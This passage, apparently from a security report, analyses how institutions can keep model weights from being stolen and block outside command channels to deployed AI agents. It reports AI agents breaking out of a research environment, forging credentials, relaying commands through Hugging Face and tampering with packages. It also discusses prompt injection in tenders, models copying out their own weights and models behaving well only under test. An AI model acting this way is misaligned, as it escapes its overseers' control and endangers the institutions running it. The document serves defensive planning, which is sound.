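The American case is the clearest. Soon after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Navy Secretary Frank Knox claimed that a fifth column in Hawaii had done some of the most effective work of the war. On 12 February 1942, the columnist Walter Lippmann warned of a similar danger on the West Coast. A week later, President Roosevelt signed the order that led to the removal and confinement of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, about two thirds of them American citizens. Four decades later,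 a commission set up by Congress found no documented act of espionage, sabotage or fifth-column activity by Japanese Americans or Japanese residents on the West Coast. In 1988 Congress apologized and granted each survivor $20,000.

Hawaii is a rough comparison. About 150,000 people of Japanese descent lived there, much closer to the fighting than those on the mainland, and the authorities interned only a small fraction of them. No wave of sabotage followed, so it is hard to argue that mass internment made the mainland safer.

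Reducing *e* in the harm formula assumes that a defender can shrink the hostile group by a chosen amount. When the defender can't tell who is hostile, as with internment, nearly all of the effort and suffering falls on people who were never part of that group. Roberts's operation had its faults, but it did pick out individuals by what they tried to do.

### Where AI systems differ from people

Insurgents rely on their patron for supplies such as ammunition and food, and many also need a border to retreat across, so they weaken over time when the patron leaves. The ministry's agents get their computing power from the ministry or its cloud supplier, so cutting their links to a coordinator removes direction but leaves their access and abilities as they were. Because the RAND findings are mainly about supplies, they are weaker evidence for cutting an AI system's command channel than they first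 appear.

Perigoe had to find sympathizers among her acquaintances, and each of them could have refused or gone to the police. Copies of a model don't need a recruiter, because they share their training. The ministry's three agents might act together without exchanging messages if each can work out what the others would do in its place. Different instructions and further training can make copies behave differently, but to the extent that they can still predict one another, cutting a link prevents less coordination than it would among people.

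The same similarity makes some suspicion more reasonable, because one copy's behavior is evidence about the other copies. If the software agent tries to send staff records to an outsider, the ministry has a good reason to pause the procurement agent as well, even if that agent has done nothing wrong. Officials who inferred disloyalty from a person's ancestry were wrong because, unlike a copy's behavior, ancestry is almost no help in predicting what someone will do.

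The speed of AI systems mostly favors the attacker. The median insurgency in Connable and Libicki's study lasted ten years, and the *Englandspiel* went on for about two. AI agents can exchange more text in seconds than Lauwers could have sent in months of Morse code, so if a defender cuts the link a week late, all the important messages may already have passed. Impersonation is also harder. MI5's officers had time to discuss each reply, but an AI coordinator might notice even a short delay, so a defender would probably have to automate the deception.

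Defenders have a large advantage that no wartime government had, because the developer of a model can log what its copies do, examine their internal workings, pause them and retrain them. The developer can also repeat Roberts's trick by running a copy thousands of times in a sandbox with a false coordinator and measuring how often it cooperates. Even occasional cooperation is important evidence, while a complete lack of it is weaker evidence because a model that recognizes the test may behave well only during it.

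Pausing an agent on suspicion alone interrupts some of the ministry's work, which is far less harmful than putting innocent families in camps, as happened in 1942. A defender can therefore act on weaker evidence, which strengthens the case for working on the embedded group directly. Governments often cut off insurgents' supplies because they couldn't reach the insurgents, but the ministry can switch off its agents in an afternoon. However, a developer can switch off only copies on machines it controls, not a copy that someone has stolen.

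## Keeping model weights from leaving

Whoever holds a model's stolen weights can use them to create a new outside coordinator, and can also train away the model's refusals. Other links, such as command channels, only connect embedded systems to a coordinator that already exists.

In the harm formula, a theft raises *o* rather than *q*. If a stolen copy doubled the coordinator's strength in the multiplier case, the expected harm would rise from 60 to 115. Cutting every link afterwards would reduce it only to 35, compared with 20 without the theft. A hostile service with a copy of the model behind the ministry's agents could also test thousands of manipulations in private and use only those that work.

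Because the theft of model weights can't be undone, defenses try to prevent copying or slow it enough that someone notices before it is complete.

### Theft by people and removal by the model

Outside hackers or employees with legitimate access may steal weights. They usually have computers to run the model on, and an employee can carry a drive out of the building. A model that copies its own weights out has to use the network unless a person helps it, then find somewhere to run. But it already works inside the developer's systems, possibly with credentials that a hacker would need months to get.

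Some defenses work whether a person or an AI system copies the weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of controls, recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices, and restricting access by role. These controls also cover an AI agent, as long as the developer treats it as a user whose role doesn't include reading the weights. A cap on outgoing data works in both cases too, because it limits the number of bytes sent regardless of who sends them.

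Other defenses address either theft by staff or a model copying itself out, but not both. Vetting staff and banning portable drives will not stop a model from copying itself over the network, and restricting an agent's tools will not stop an engineer with his own login from taking the weights.

The developer is responsible for most of this work because the ministry's agents reach their model over a network. The ministry becomes responsible if it hosts the model itself, as it might for classified work.

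### Using the size of the weights

Most secrets are small enough to leave in a fraction of a second, but the weights of a large model fill terabytes. A defender can exploit this with *egress control*, which here means a cap on how much data may leave the servers that hold the weights. The numbers in this example are illustrative:

1. A model has one trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 2 TB.
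2. The servers mostly send text, which is compact, so the operator allows 10 GB of output a day.
3. A thief who uses the whole allowance needs 2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 days.
4. If the thief first compresses the weights 16-fold, to 125 GB, the removal takes 12.5 days. With 100-fold compression, to 20 GB, it takes 2 days.

The delay helps only if somebody is looking for the theft. With a 1% chance of detection each day, the thief has a 13% chance of going unnoticed if the removal takes 200 days, an 88% chance if it takes 12.5 days and a 98% chance if it takes 2. If the daily chance of detection is only 0.1%, even the 200-day removal goes unnoticed 82% of the time.

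The example is pessimistic in one way, because it assumes a thief could use the whole allowance. That would crowd out real customers, who would complain. If he can use only a tenth of it unnoticed, the thefts in the example would take ten times as long.

Egress control protects a developer's largest models much better than its small, cheap ones. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB and could leave in less than two days, even without compression.

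Limiting outgoing data works best where little needs to leave. Suppose a ministry hosts a trillion-parameter model for its own three agents, which together send 100 MB a day outside. If outgoing data were capped at that amount, stealing the uncompressed weights would take about 55 years, and even with 100-fold compression it would take 200 days. A public service has to send far more data, so its cap would have to be higher and the weights could be stolen sooner.

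Defenders can use compression too. If the operator compresses its outgoing text tenfold, it can lower the cap from 10 GB to 1 GB without refusing any customer, and the 12.5-day theft takes 125 days again. A cap is also simple enough to enforce on a basic device at the exit, which is easier to secure than thousands of servers running complicated software. But a cap does not stop short orders, which fit under any usable limit.

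### How much a thief can compress

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) examined the compression step in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They assume an attacker who has already broken into a server that answers customers' requests and can read the unencrypted weights. He isn't physically present, so he must send the weights out over the network. The defender checks that outgoing traffic looks like normal output, so the attacker must hide the weights inside ordinary responses to accounts he controls.

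They calculate the number of days needed as

**T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)**

- *M* is the size of the model in bits.
- *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression, such as 1/32.
- *E* is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day.
- *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls.
- *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

With a fixed daily chance of detection *p*, the attacker finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, at most 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of at most one tenth and a detection chance of 0.1% a day. Putting their upper limits into the formula gives the attacker's fastest times:

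| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

For the text service, compression raises the attacker's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. Adding one image a day to the service helps the attacker even more than 32-fold compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send images, voice and video to users. The language model servers would then need to send only text, so the operator could set a much tighter cap on their outgoing data.

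The paper's model of weight theft leaves out some factors that would hurt the attacker. In the model, heavier activity doesn't raise the attacker's chance of being caught. The model also omits the computing work needed to compress the weights on the victim's own machines, which a defender might notice.

#### The experiments

Developers normally compress a model to run it cheaply, so the compressed version has to work immediately. But a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training on his own computers. Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They reduced it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and then retrained it on one billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 0.014% of the number used in its original training.

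On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the repaired model scored 54.9%, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model compressed to the same level with a leading conventional method scored 23.5%, no better than guessing. Random weights that received the same retraining scored 25.6%, so the retraining didn't simply teach the model the answers.

Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 ÷ 1.15 is closer to 14. At about 28-fold, the score fell to 48.4%. Their results were weaker for a version with 7 billion parameters. Compressing it about tenfold cut its score from 70.5% to 48.5%, and at about fivefold their method did no better than the conventional one. They repaired this model with only 50 million tokens, so a thief with more computing power could probably recover more of the lost performance.

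The evidence for the abstract's upper figure of 100-fold is weaker. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, stayed close to the originals even at 160-fold compression, but they didn't fully test whether the compressed model still worked. A defender could reasonably plan for 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as a serious possibility, especially since the weight measurements suggest that larger models compress better.

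#### Three defenses inside the weights

To make a model's weights harder to compress, Brown and colleagues gave it extra training that penalized regularities in the weights. This would lengthen a theft by only 3–10%, so one that took ten days would take eleven at most.

The server can periodically transform its weights without changing the model's outputs, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues showed that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer of the model. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, so the defense may still have some value.

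The third defense, a *forensic watermark*, hides a 128-bit message in a copy of the weights to record when and where the developer made that copy. It doesn't prevent theft, but if each server holds a differently marked copy, the developer can tell which server a stolen copy came from. Marking a layer took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor, and the full message remained intact after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

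Brown and colleagues prefer watermarking because it is cheap and fairly robust. But they didn't test deliberate removal, and a thief who used their compression method would retrain the model on about 800 times as many tokens as their watermark test used. The developer also needs the stolen weights to read the watermark, and an intelligence service that runs its copy in secret won't publish them. Watermarks could help a developer find and fix the vulnerability that a thief used, but they don't remove the coordinator.

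### Checking outputs against honest inference

A cap limits how much data leaves a server, and a further defense limits how much of that data can be stolen weights. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) check whether the responses leaving a server are the ones the model would really have produced. *Inference* means running a trained model to get an output.

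A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a *seed*. The same model with the same input and seed should therefore write the same text. In practice, tiny rounding differences change a few tokens, about 2% in these experiments. A thief who hides weights in the responses has to change tokens to encode them, and most of those changes won't match what the model would write from the same input and seed.

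The check works like this:

1. A gateway logs every input and output, along with the seed.
2. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample of the logs and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. It scores each token by how likely honest inference with that seed would have been to produce it.
4. It flags the tokens that score too low, and the security team investigates.

Verifying the responses takes much less compute than generating them did, because the verifying server already has the full text and can score every position in one pass instead of generating the text again token by token.

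Sampling also reduces the amount of checking needed. If a service sends 1 TB of text a day in messages of 2 KB, it sends 500 million messages. If a thief alters 1% of them, or 5 million, checking one message in 5,000 would catch about 1,000 altered messages.

#### How much can still get through

The thief can still use the positions where the check would accept more than one token. If it would accept two, his choice between them sends one bit. In general, if the set of acceptable tokens at position *t* is *Aₜ*, a response can carry at most

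**Σ log₂|Aₜ|** bits.

A position with only one acceptable token carries no hidden bits. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens, a 500-token response can carry about 10 hidden bits. Without the check, a thief who could write any token from a vocabulary of 130,000 could send about 17 bits at each position, or about 8,500 in total.

Rinberg and colleagues measured the acceptable sets on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and responses of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the original capacity. The researchers estimate that a theft taking about a day without the check would take more than 200 days with it.

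The 200-fold slowdown is a calculated limit, since they didn't run an actual theft. A real thief would probably steal less than the limit allows. However, the figure assumes that he could otherwise use the full output capacity. Brown and colleagues' attacker can use only a tenth of it because his responses have to look normal. If the two papers' percentages are comparable, the check slows that attacker only about 20-fold. Compressing the weights 16-fold would still cut a 200-day theft to 12.5 days.

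The rate of false alarms is unclear. The abstract gives it as less than 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives it as 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to each token and the operator checks a billion tokens a day, there would be up to 10 million false flags a day at the first rate, or 100,000 at the second. Either way, the security team couldn't investigate each flag and would have to look for patterns across many of them. Rinberg and colleagues leave that step to the operator, because the right way to combine flags depends on how the thief spreads the data.

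#### What the check assumes

Rinberg and colleagues give the attacker a lot of power. He controls the inference server, writes the outgoing messages, and can have accomplices who send any request they like. But their guarantee requires that:

- data can leave only through the gateway, so there are no *side channels*, such as the timing of responses or the power that a chip uses;
- the verifying server and its copy of the model are honest;
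- nobody can alter the logs;
- the thief can't predict which messages the server will check;
- every message that leaves answers a logged request.

The second assumption is hard to meet, because an attacker who can take over the inference servers may also reach the verification server. The operator can make such an attack harder by keeping the verification server almost entirely disconnected, since it doesn't have to answer customers quickly.

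The check also protects better against theft by people than against removal by the model. Suppose a misaligned agent opens the weight file and writes parts of it into its answers. Those answers would pass the check, because the trusted copy would write the same tokens from the same input. Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behavior. Preventing this requires access controls that keep the agent away from the file, and a cap on output in case those controls fail.

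### Protecting weights in memory

While a model is in use, its weights have to be in the memory of *accelerators*, the specialized chips that run it. Many developers rent these chips in data centers that other companies own, so an attacker might read the memory or tap the connection to it without going through the customer gateway.

In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) describe a software defense meant to make copied weights useless. Software normally stores weights in large, continuous blocks in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out which bytes belong to which part of the model. CloakLM shuffles the order of the model's layers and scatters the pieces across memory. The legitimate software keeps a map, so the model runs normally. CloakLM also fills the spare capacity of the connection between processor and accelerator with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying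 data through it.

In tests without the CloakLM defense, Jain and colleagues reconstructed up to 11 GB of a model from raw memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't reconstruct even 64 MB in the same time. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. It didn't slow down the model when running, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte.

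For the other kind of attack, in which somebody physically taps the connection, they used a software emulation and a small image classifier. Shuffling cut the accuracy of the stolen classifier from about 90% to 50%, which is what guessing would give.

The scrambling matters more than the slowdown, because even at the slower rate, 2 TB would pass through one such connection in less than six hours. But once a thief has the scrambled bytes, he isn't limited to eight hours. He can spend months trying to unscramble them, perhaps with better methods than Jain and colleagues tried. They say they aim to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret. CloakLM also assumes that the machine running the model is trustworthy, so it won't stop an attacker or agent that has taken over that machine and can read the map.

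Hardware isolation, known as *confidential computing*, gives stronger protection against the owner of the data center. The chips create a protected area that the owner's software can't read, and they encrypt data moving between processor and accelerator. Jain and colleagues describe several gaps:

- The weights are still unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory, where access rules protect them, so someone who can probe the chip physically may be able to read them.
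- Isolation adds roughly 10–20% to response times, which discourages companies from using it.
- One machine without the feature breaks the protection for a model that runs across many machines.

The SL5 Task Force, which writes security requirements for AI laboratories, notes that current chips cannot stop a series of operations that are each permitted but together carry data out. An agent could therefore take model weights without breaking any rule.

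### Security levels and what laboratories have reached

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
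| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The levels matter for the force-multiplier view because a state is one of the most plausible outside coordinators. A laboratory at SL3 may be safe from criminals but still lose its weights to an intelligence service. Rinberg and colleagues designed their check mainly to help a developer move from SL3 to SL4.

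SL5 is still largely a goal. The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart et al., 2026), in May 2026. The standard has ten families of controls and builds on the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The task force expects to revise it significantly. It wants laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, which means starting the slowest work, such as new hardware, well before that decision.

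Some of that work may not succeed. The SL5 Task Force doesn't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, or whether anyone can secure long-distance network connections against a top intelligence service. If the connections can't be secured, laboratories might have to move large amounts of data between sites on physical drives, which could rule out training one model across several distant data centers. The standard says that some requirements may need government help.

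The SL5 Task Force mainly has in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using a model internally than from serving customers. Such a laboratory could tolerate a very low cap on outgoing data, like the ministry's 100 MB a day, which would help the defender. But its research agents would probably need broad access inside the network, so the cap would have to surround the whole research environment.

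It is harder to say which security level laboratories have reached now. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the task force gave a personal estimate that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that some had started on SL4. That estimate is well over a year old.

Companies also use their own security scales. Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, but that level isn't equivalent to RAND's SL3. The protections included early limits on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold Anthropic's model weights, so at least one large developer has put the size defense into practice.

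Shared standards that outsiders could use to check such claims are only now appearing. In July 2026, a workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards institute, included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and the SL5 standard. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's first public draft on the subject, was published the same month. Until outside testers apply such standards, a laboratory's claim to have reached a security level rests mostly on its own assessment.

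### What these defenses leave open

Side channels vary widely in speed, and the faster ones are more dangerous. A channel that leaks 1,000 bits a second would need about 500 years to carry 2 TB of weights, or 5 years with 100-fold compression, so the weights' size is a good defense against it. Direct access to an accelerator's memory is millions of times faster, so the defender depends on hardware isolation and physical security there.

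Insiders can avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a drive, since a 2 TB drive fits in a pocket. Brown et al. and Rinberg et al. both exclude physical theft from their analyses. The defenses are older measures: requiring two people to approve any access to the weights, disabling ports, and searching people who leave the server rooms. These also make it harder for a model to recruit a human helper, since persuading one employee would no longer be enough.

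A rival can also build a similar model without taking the weights. It can train a new model on the old one's outputs, although Brown and colleagues note that such copies are usually much worse than the original. It can also steal the methods used to build the original. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of these methods, so a cap on outgoing data would not protect them. But a similar model is less useful than an exact copy to a coordinator who wants to know how the ministry's agents will behave.

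Preventing theft doesn't help when a model's weights are public, because anyone can already run the model as an outside coordinator. An institution that builds its agents on such a model should assume that adversaries have the same weights and have used them to test their manipulations. It has to protect its agents by controlling the instructions and data that reach them.

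## Blocking command channels from outside

A coordinator that can't steal a model can still try to direct copies that are already deployed. To do so, it needs a *command channel*, a path that brings instructions in and usually takes results out. A cap on outgoing data won't stop short orders, so defenders have to control where an agent can connect, which text it treats as an order, and what software it runs.

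Blocking only outgoing messages still helps. A coordinator that hears nothing back from the ministry's procurement agent doesn't know whether its orders arrived. It can tell the agent to favor one bidder, then wait for the ministry to announce the contract, but it will struggle to run a long operation in which each order depends on the result of the last one.

### Four routes for instructions

The simplest command channel is a direct connection to a server that the coordinator controls. The machine inside the network usually opens the connection, because firewalls tend to refuse incoming connections and allow outgoing ones. The coordinator only has to leave orders on the server, and the machine checks for them at intervals.

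Two systems that can't contact each other may both have access to a shared service, which can carry messages between them or connect onward to the internet. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. According to the company's technical report of August 2026, the agents controlled some of the captured machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face. The machines checked the dataset for commands every five seconds and posted their results there. Traffic like this is hard to spot because it goes to a well-known site that many people use for work.

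An agent can also receive outside instructions in text it reads as part of its job, which is called *prompt injection*. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. A bidder might add a line on page 40 of its tender telling any AI system to rank this bid first. The ministry can't block the tender, because the agent has to read it. The attack can work without a misaligned model or a break-in, and the bidder can keep sending instructions as long as it can submit documents.

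The last route is a compromised update. Agents regularly get new weights, software, tools and standing instructions, and an outsider who alters any of these can reach every agent that installs the altered version. During the July incident, agents replaced the contents of a trusted software package in OpenAI's internal store. The company found no evidence that any other system ran the replacement.

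| Route | What the defender can block | What to log | What to authenticate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Every destination that isn't on a permitted list | Destination, time and size of each attempt, including refused ones | The server at the other end |
| Shared service | Requests that make the service connect onward | Which agent caused each onward connection | The agent, by its own credential |
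| Text the agent reads | Actions that the task doesn't require | The text, and what the agent did after reading it | The person giving instructions |
| Compromised update | Unsigned files and outdated versions | Which version each agent runs, and since when | The publisher and the exact contents |

Prompt injection is the hardest of these channels to block with authentication. The ministry can verify that a tender came from the bidder, but a genuine bidder can still put malicious instructions in it.

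### Defenses from the network inward

The best starting point is to give an agent no outbound access by default. The ministry's personnel agent doesn't need the web, so it shouldn't be able to reach it. The rule should also cover supporting requests, such as looking up a site's address, because those leave the network too.

Denying access by default also spares the defender from having to find every server the coordinator might use, which would be necessary if the defender blocked only known bad destinations. The coordinator must instead find a way through one of the few routes the defender has opened.

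Some agents need outside access, so the next defense is to limit them to a short list of permitted destinations. What strangers can do on those sites matters more than how many are listed. A site that only publishes official software is fairly safe, but one where anyone can post files or run programs can relay traffic to anywhere. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment used their limited web access to set up a relay on Hugging Face and sent a search engine query through it, so even a list containing only Hugging Face would in effect have allowed access to the whole internet.

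A *broker*, a program that inspects an agent's requests and makes connections on its behalf, can further restrict the agent's contact with outside systems. It might let the agent download a named package but refuse to upload anything, and it can reject unusually long or frequent requests. Even a download request sends some information out, because the agent chooses the address, so it could contain a disguised message. The broker also needs protection, since an agent that takes it over can use all of its connections.

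Credentials determine what an agent can do once it has connected. Before the incident, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the internal store of software packages. Agents used it to leave messages for one another there, without exploiting any flaw. With a separate credential for each task, the ministry can see which agent did what and can revoke one agent's access without stopping the others. Having each credential expire after an hour limits how long a stolen one can be used.

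Agents may also find credentials that nobody gave them. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. A broker can stop an agent from using such credentials by removing any that the agent includes in a request and adding the approved one itself. The agent then never sees the approved credential.

#### Separating instructions from data

Network controls can't distinguish an honest tender from one that contains planted instructions. Software that scans text for such instructions helps, but an outsider can keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of planted instructions and a bidder makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

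A stronger defense limits what the text can cause. For the procurement agent, it could work like this:

1. An official gives the task to a planning model, which never sees the tenders.
2. The planning model writes a fixed procedure, such as "extract the price and delivery date from each tender, then sort by price".
3. A second model reads the tenders. It has no tools and can't send messages.
4. Ordinary software accepts only a number and a date from the second model, and rejects anything else.
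5. The software carries out the procedure.

A tender that contains "email the staff list to this address" now has no effect, because the model that reads it can't send email and the software that receives its answer won't accept a sentence. The bidder can still make that model report a false price, but an official can catch this by checking the winning tender, which is much easier than checking everything an agent might have done.

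This separation works well for extracting facts, but less well for open-ended work. If the ministry asks an agent to read a long complaint and do whatever seems appropriate, the complaint has to influence the agent's actions. For work like this, the ministry can limit what the agent can do or ask a person to approve important actions.

#### Signing updates

The publisher computes a short fingerprint of each update and signs it with a secret key. The ministry's machines check the signature with the matching public key before installing anything. They should also refuse older versions, or an outsider could reinstall one with a known flaw. For an AI agent, these checks have to cover weights, tools and standing instructions as well as ordinary software.

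Checking a package's contents matters because its name can be misleading. Agents altered a package in OpenAI's store but kept its trusted name, so a system requesting it by name could have received the altered version. A system that compared the file with a fingerprint from a separate, trusted source would have rejected it.

A signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the file is safe. It also fails if someone steals the key. The same agents stole a key that the store used to sign administrator credentials and used it to make valid credentials for themselves. The ministry could require two signatures on each update, one from the publisher and one from its own security team, with the keys on machines that no agent can reach. It could also try each update on one agent for a week before installing it on the others, though the trial would miss a fault that activates later.

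### Paths through other services

An agent said to have no internet access usually lacks only a direct connection. If the software agent can reach the ministry's package store, and the store downloads any package it doesn't have, the agent can trigger an internet connection by requesting a missing package. This is a *transitive path*, meaning that if A can reach B and B can reach C, A may be able to reach C.

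To find these paths, the defender can:

1. list every service the agent can reach;
2. list everything those services can reach, assuming that the agent has taken them over;
3. repeat the second step for each new service until the list stops growing;
4. look for anything on the list that is outside the institution.

Assuming a complete takeover is reasonable even though the package store is supposed to fetch only packages. OpenAI's store had the same purpose, but OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in it that let them reach the open internet. A defender who had listed only the store's intended functions would have missed that path.

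The safest fix is to fill the package store on a schedule from a separate machine, so that nothing the agent does can trigger a download. Programmers then have to wait for new packages. A less strict option is to give the store its own short list of permitted destinations, enforced by equipment the store can't reconfigure. An agent that took over the store could then reach only the official package sites.

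The list of paths also goes out of date. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials created new entry points in OpenAI's cloud network, potentially exposing some internal systems to traffic from the internet. So neither an agent nor any service it can reach should have permission to change the network.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI lists its network changes in a table in part IX.A of the technical report. They all appear under the heading "Changes made", but the wording shows that many were unfinished. The table also includes the emergency steps the company took from 20 July.

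| Status in August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Completed during the response | Denied all outbound access from the affected research environment at first, and removed the package store from it |
| | Deleted private links to the company's web access service and blocked the creation of new internet-facing entry points |
| In force, by OpenAI's description | High-risk work has no direct or transitive internet access, apart from a cached web service for specific tasks |
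| | Gateways and independent firewalls enforce the limits, with two separate layers of isolation around high-risk work |
| | Several independent controls raise an alert when something tries to get around the limits |
| Under way | Restricting outbound access across the research clusters to approved destinations |
| | Isolating, restricting or replacing shared services that could offer a way around the boundary |
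| | Adding sensors and tripwires, and building tools that use OpenAI's own models to test the defenses |
| Planned | Wider searches for flaws in software, services and settings, and continuous attack tests by AI agents |

The plan addresses the right problem because it covers transitive paths and stops workloads from changing their own network boundaries. But the work on shared services, the agents' main way out, was still in progress. Removing the package store closed one such path in one environment.

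The cached web service now deserves the most scrutiny because it remains a possible path to the internet for research workloads outside the high-risk category. They may use it to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case. OpenAI gives no results from testing the new network, so it is hard to say how much safer it is.

### What happened when defenders cut off botnets

Botnet takedowns are the closest technical precedent for cutting command channels. A botnet's hijacked computers sit inside other people's networks, as embedded AI systems do, and criminals direct them from outside through control servers. Most of these computers run a simple program that waits for commands, so they do little without a controller.

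Conficker, a program that spread between Windows computers, appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of machines. Every day, the infected machines generated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) explains that the attackers needed to register only one of these addresses, while defenders had to block all of them. In early 2009, software companies, researchers and the organizations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to block the addresses.

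The blocking mostly worked, but two small errors in March 2009 let the attackers reach some of the machines. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which draws on interviews with 15 working group members, reports that nearly a million machines received a new version. The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April, the attackers used it to install a program that sold fake antivirus software.

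The longer list made the defenders' job far harder. If they had a 99.9% chance of blocking each address, independently of the others, they would block all 250 on 78% of days. To do as well against 50,000 addresses, they would need a 99.9995% chance of blocking each one. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, concludes that the containment was "temporary" and that blocking addresses in this way doesn't scale. A network that denies access by default avoids this problem. If the ministry permits only 12 destinations, the network blocks every other address, whether the coordinator has 250 or 50,000 of them.

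Members of the working group told The Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the attacker from controlling the botnet, and that their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. Piscitello cites an estimate that about seven million machines were still infected in October 2009. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million still infected six years after the cutoff, long after the attackers had abandoned them. Cutting the link made the machines much less dangerous to others, but another attacker could still take them over.

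#### Emotet and Lumma

Emotet infected computers through email and then installed other criminals' malware on them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports more than 1.6 million infected computers. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes the botnet as one of the most significant of the past decade. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its infrastructure, which cut the operators' link to the infected machines. The authorities also used the captured servers to send those machines an update that removed Emotet.

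Emotet's activity fell almost to nothing. Duncan's *Emotet Returns* (2021) reports some leftover emails in the following weeks and then no new Emotet until 15 November, about nine and a half months after the announcement. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes how the gang behind another botnet, TrickBot, helped Emotet come back. Emotet's operators had lost their own machines but could still use TrickBot's. Check Point's *Malware Spotlight* reports that activity after the return was at least half its January 2021 level.

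Lumma recovered much faster. It is a program that steals passwords and other data, and its developers rent it to other criminals. Check Point reported that Lumma's customers began complaining on 15 May 2025 that they couldn't reach its control servers. Microsoft and law enforcement agencies had taken down or blocked 2,300 internet domains and seized the control panel, according to SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt*.

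In May, the security company Trend Micro saw only a slight dip in the number of its customers' accounts that Lumma targeted. Lumma's infrastructure began growing again within weeks, and the number of targeted accounts returned to its usual level over June and July. These figures probably understate the effect, because they count attempts to infect new victims, not machines that had lost contact with their controllers. Microsoft's stated aim in *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) was to slow the criminals down and reduce their income, a more modest goal than shutting Lumma down.

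Later in 2025, someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Trend Micro describes a marked decline in activity afterward, as many customers moved to rival programs. Exposing the coordinator may therefore have done more damage than seizing its domains, though Trend Micro doesn't give comparable figures for the two. Activity was rising again by the week of 20 October.

#### Machines that carry on alone

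Some botnets keep working without their controllers. Mozi infects routers, video recorders and similar devices, which pass the program to one another without a central server. In late 2023, somebody sent out an update meant to shut it down. Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day searching for new victims, as they report in *MoZombie*. Earlier studies had found daily averages of roughly 10,000 to 20,000.

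A device infected with Mozi spreads without being told to, because that instruction is already in its program. An AI agent could depend even less on a controller, since it can make new plans when its orders stop. Anyone reasoning from botnets will therefore probably overestimate how much cutting a command channel would weaken a misaligned agent, and will learn little about instructions planted in advance. Botnets are a better guide to agents that are basically obedient but have been taking orders from the wrong person.

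The Conficker group could only ask millions of strangers to clean their computers, but the ministry can switch off its own agents and reinstall them from signed copies.

### How long a cut lasts

In these cases, the operators took from weeks (Lumma) to nine and a half months (Emotet) to recover. Conficker's controllers mostly couldn't reach its older versions for years, but only because volunteers and companies kept up the blocking. Well-known takedowns aren't a random sample, so these figures can't be used to estimate an average recovery time.

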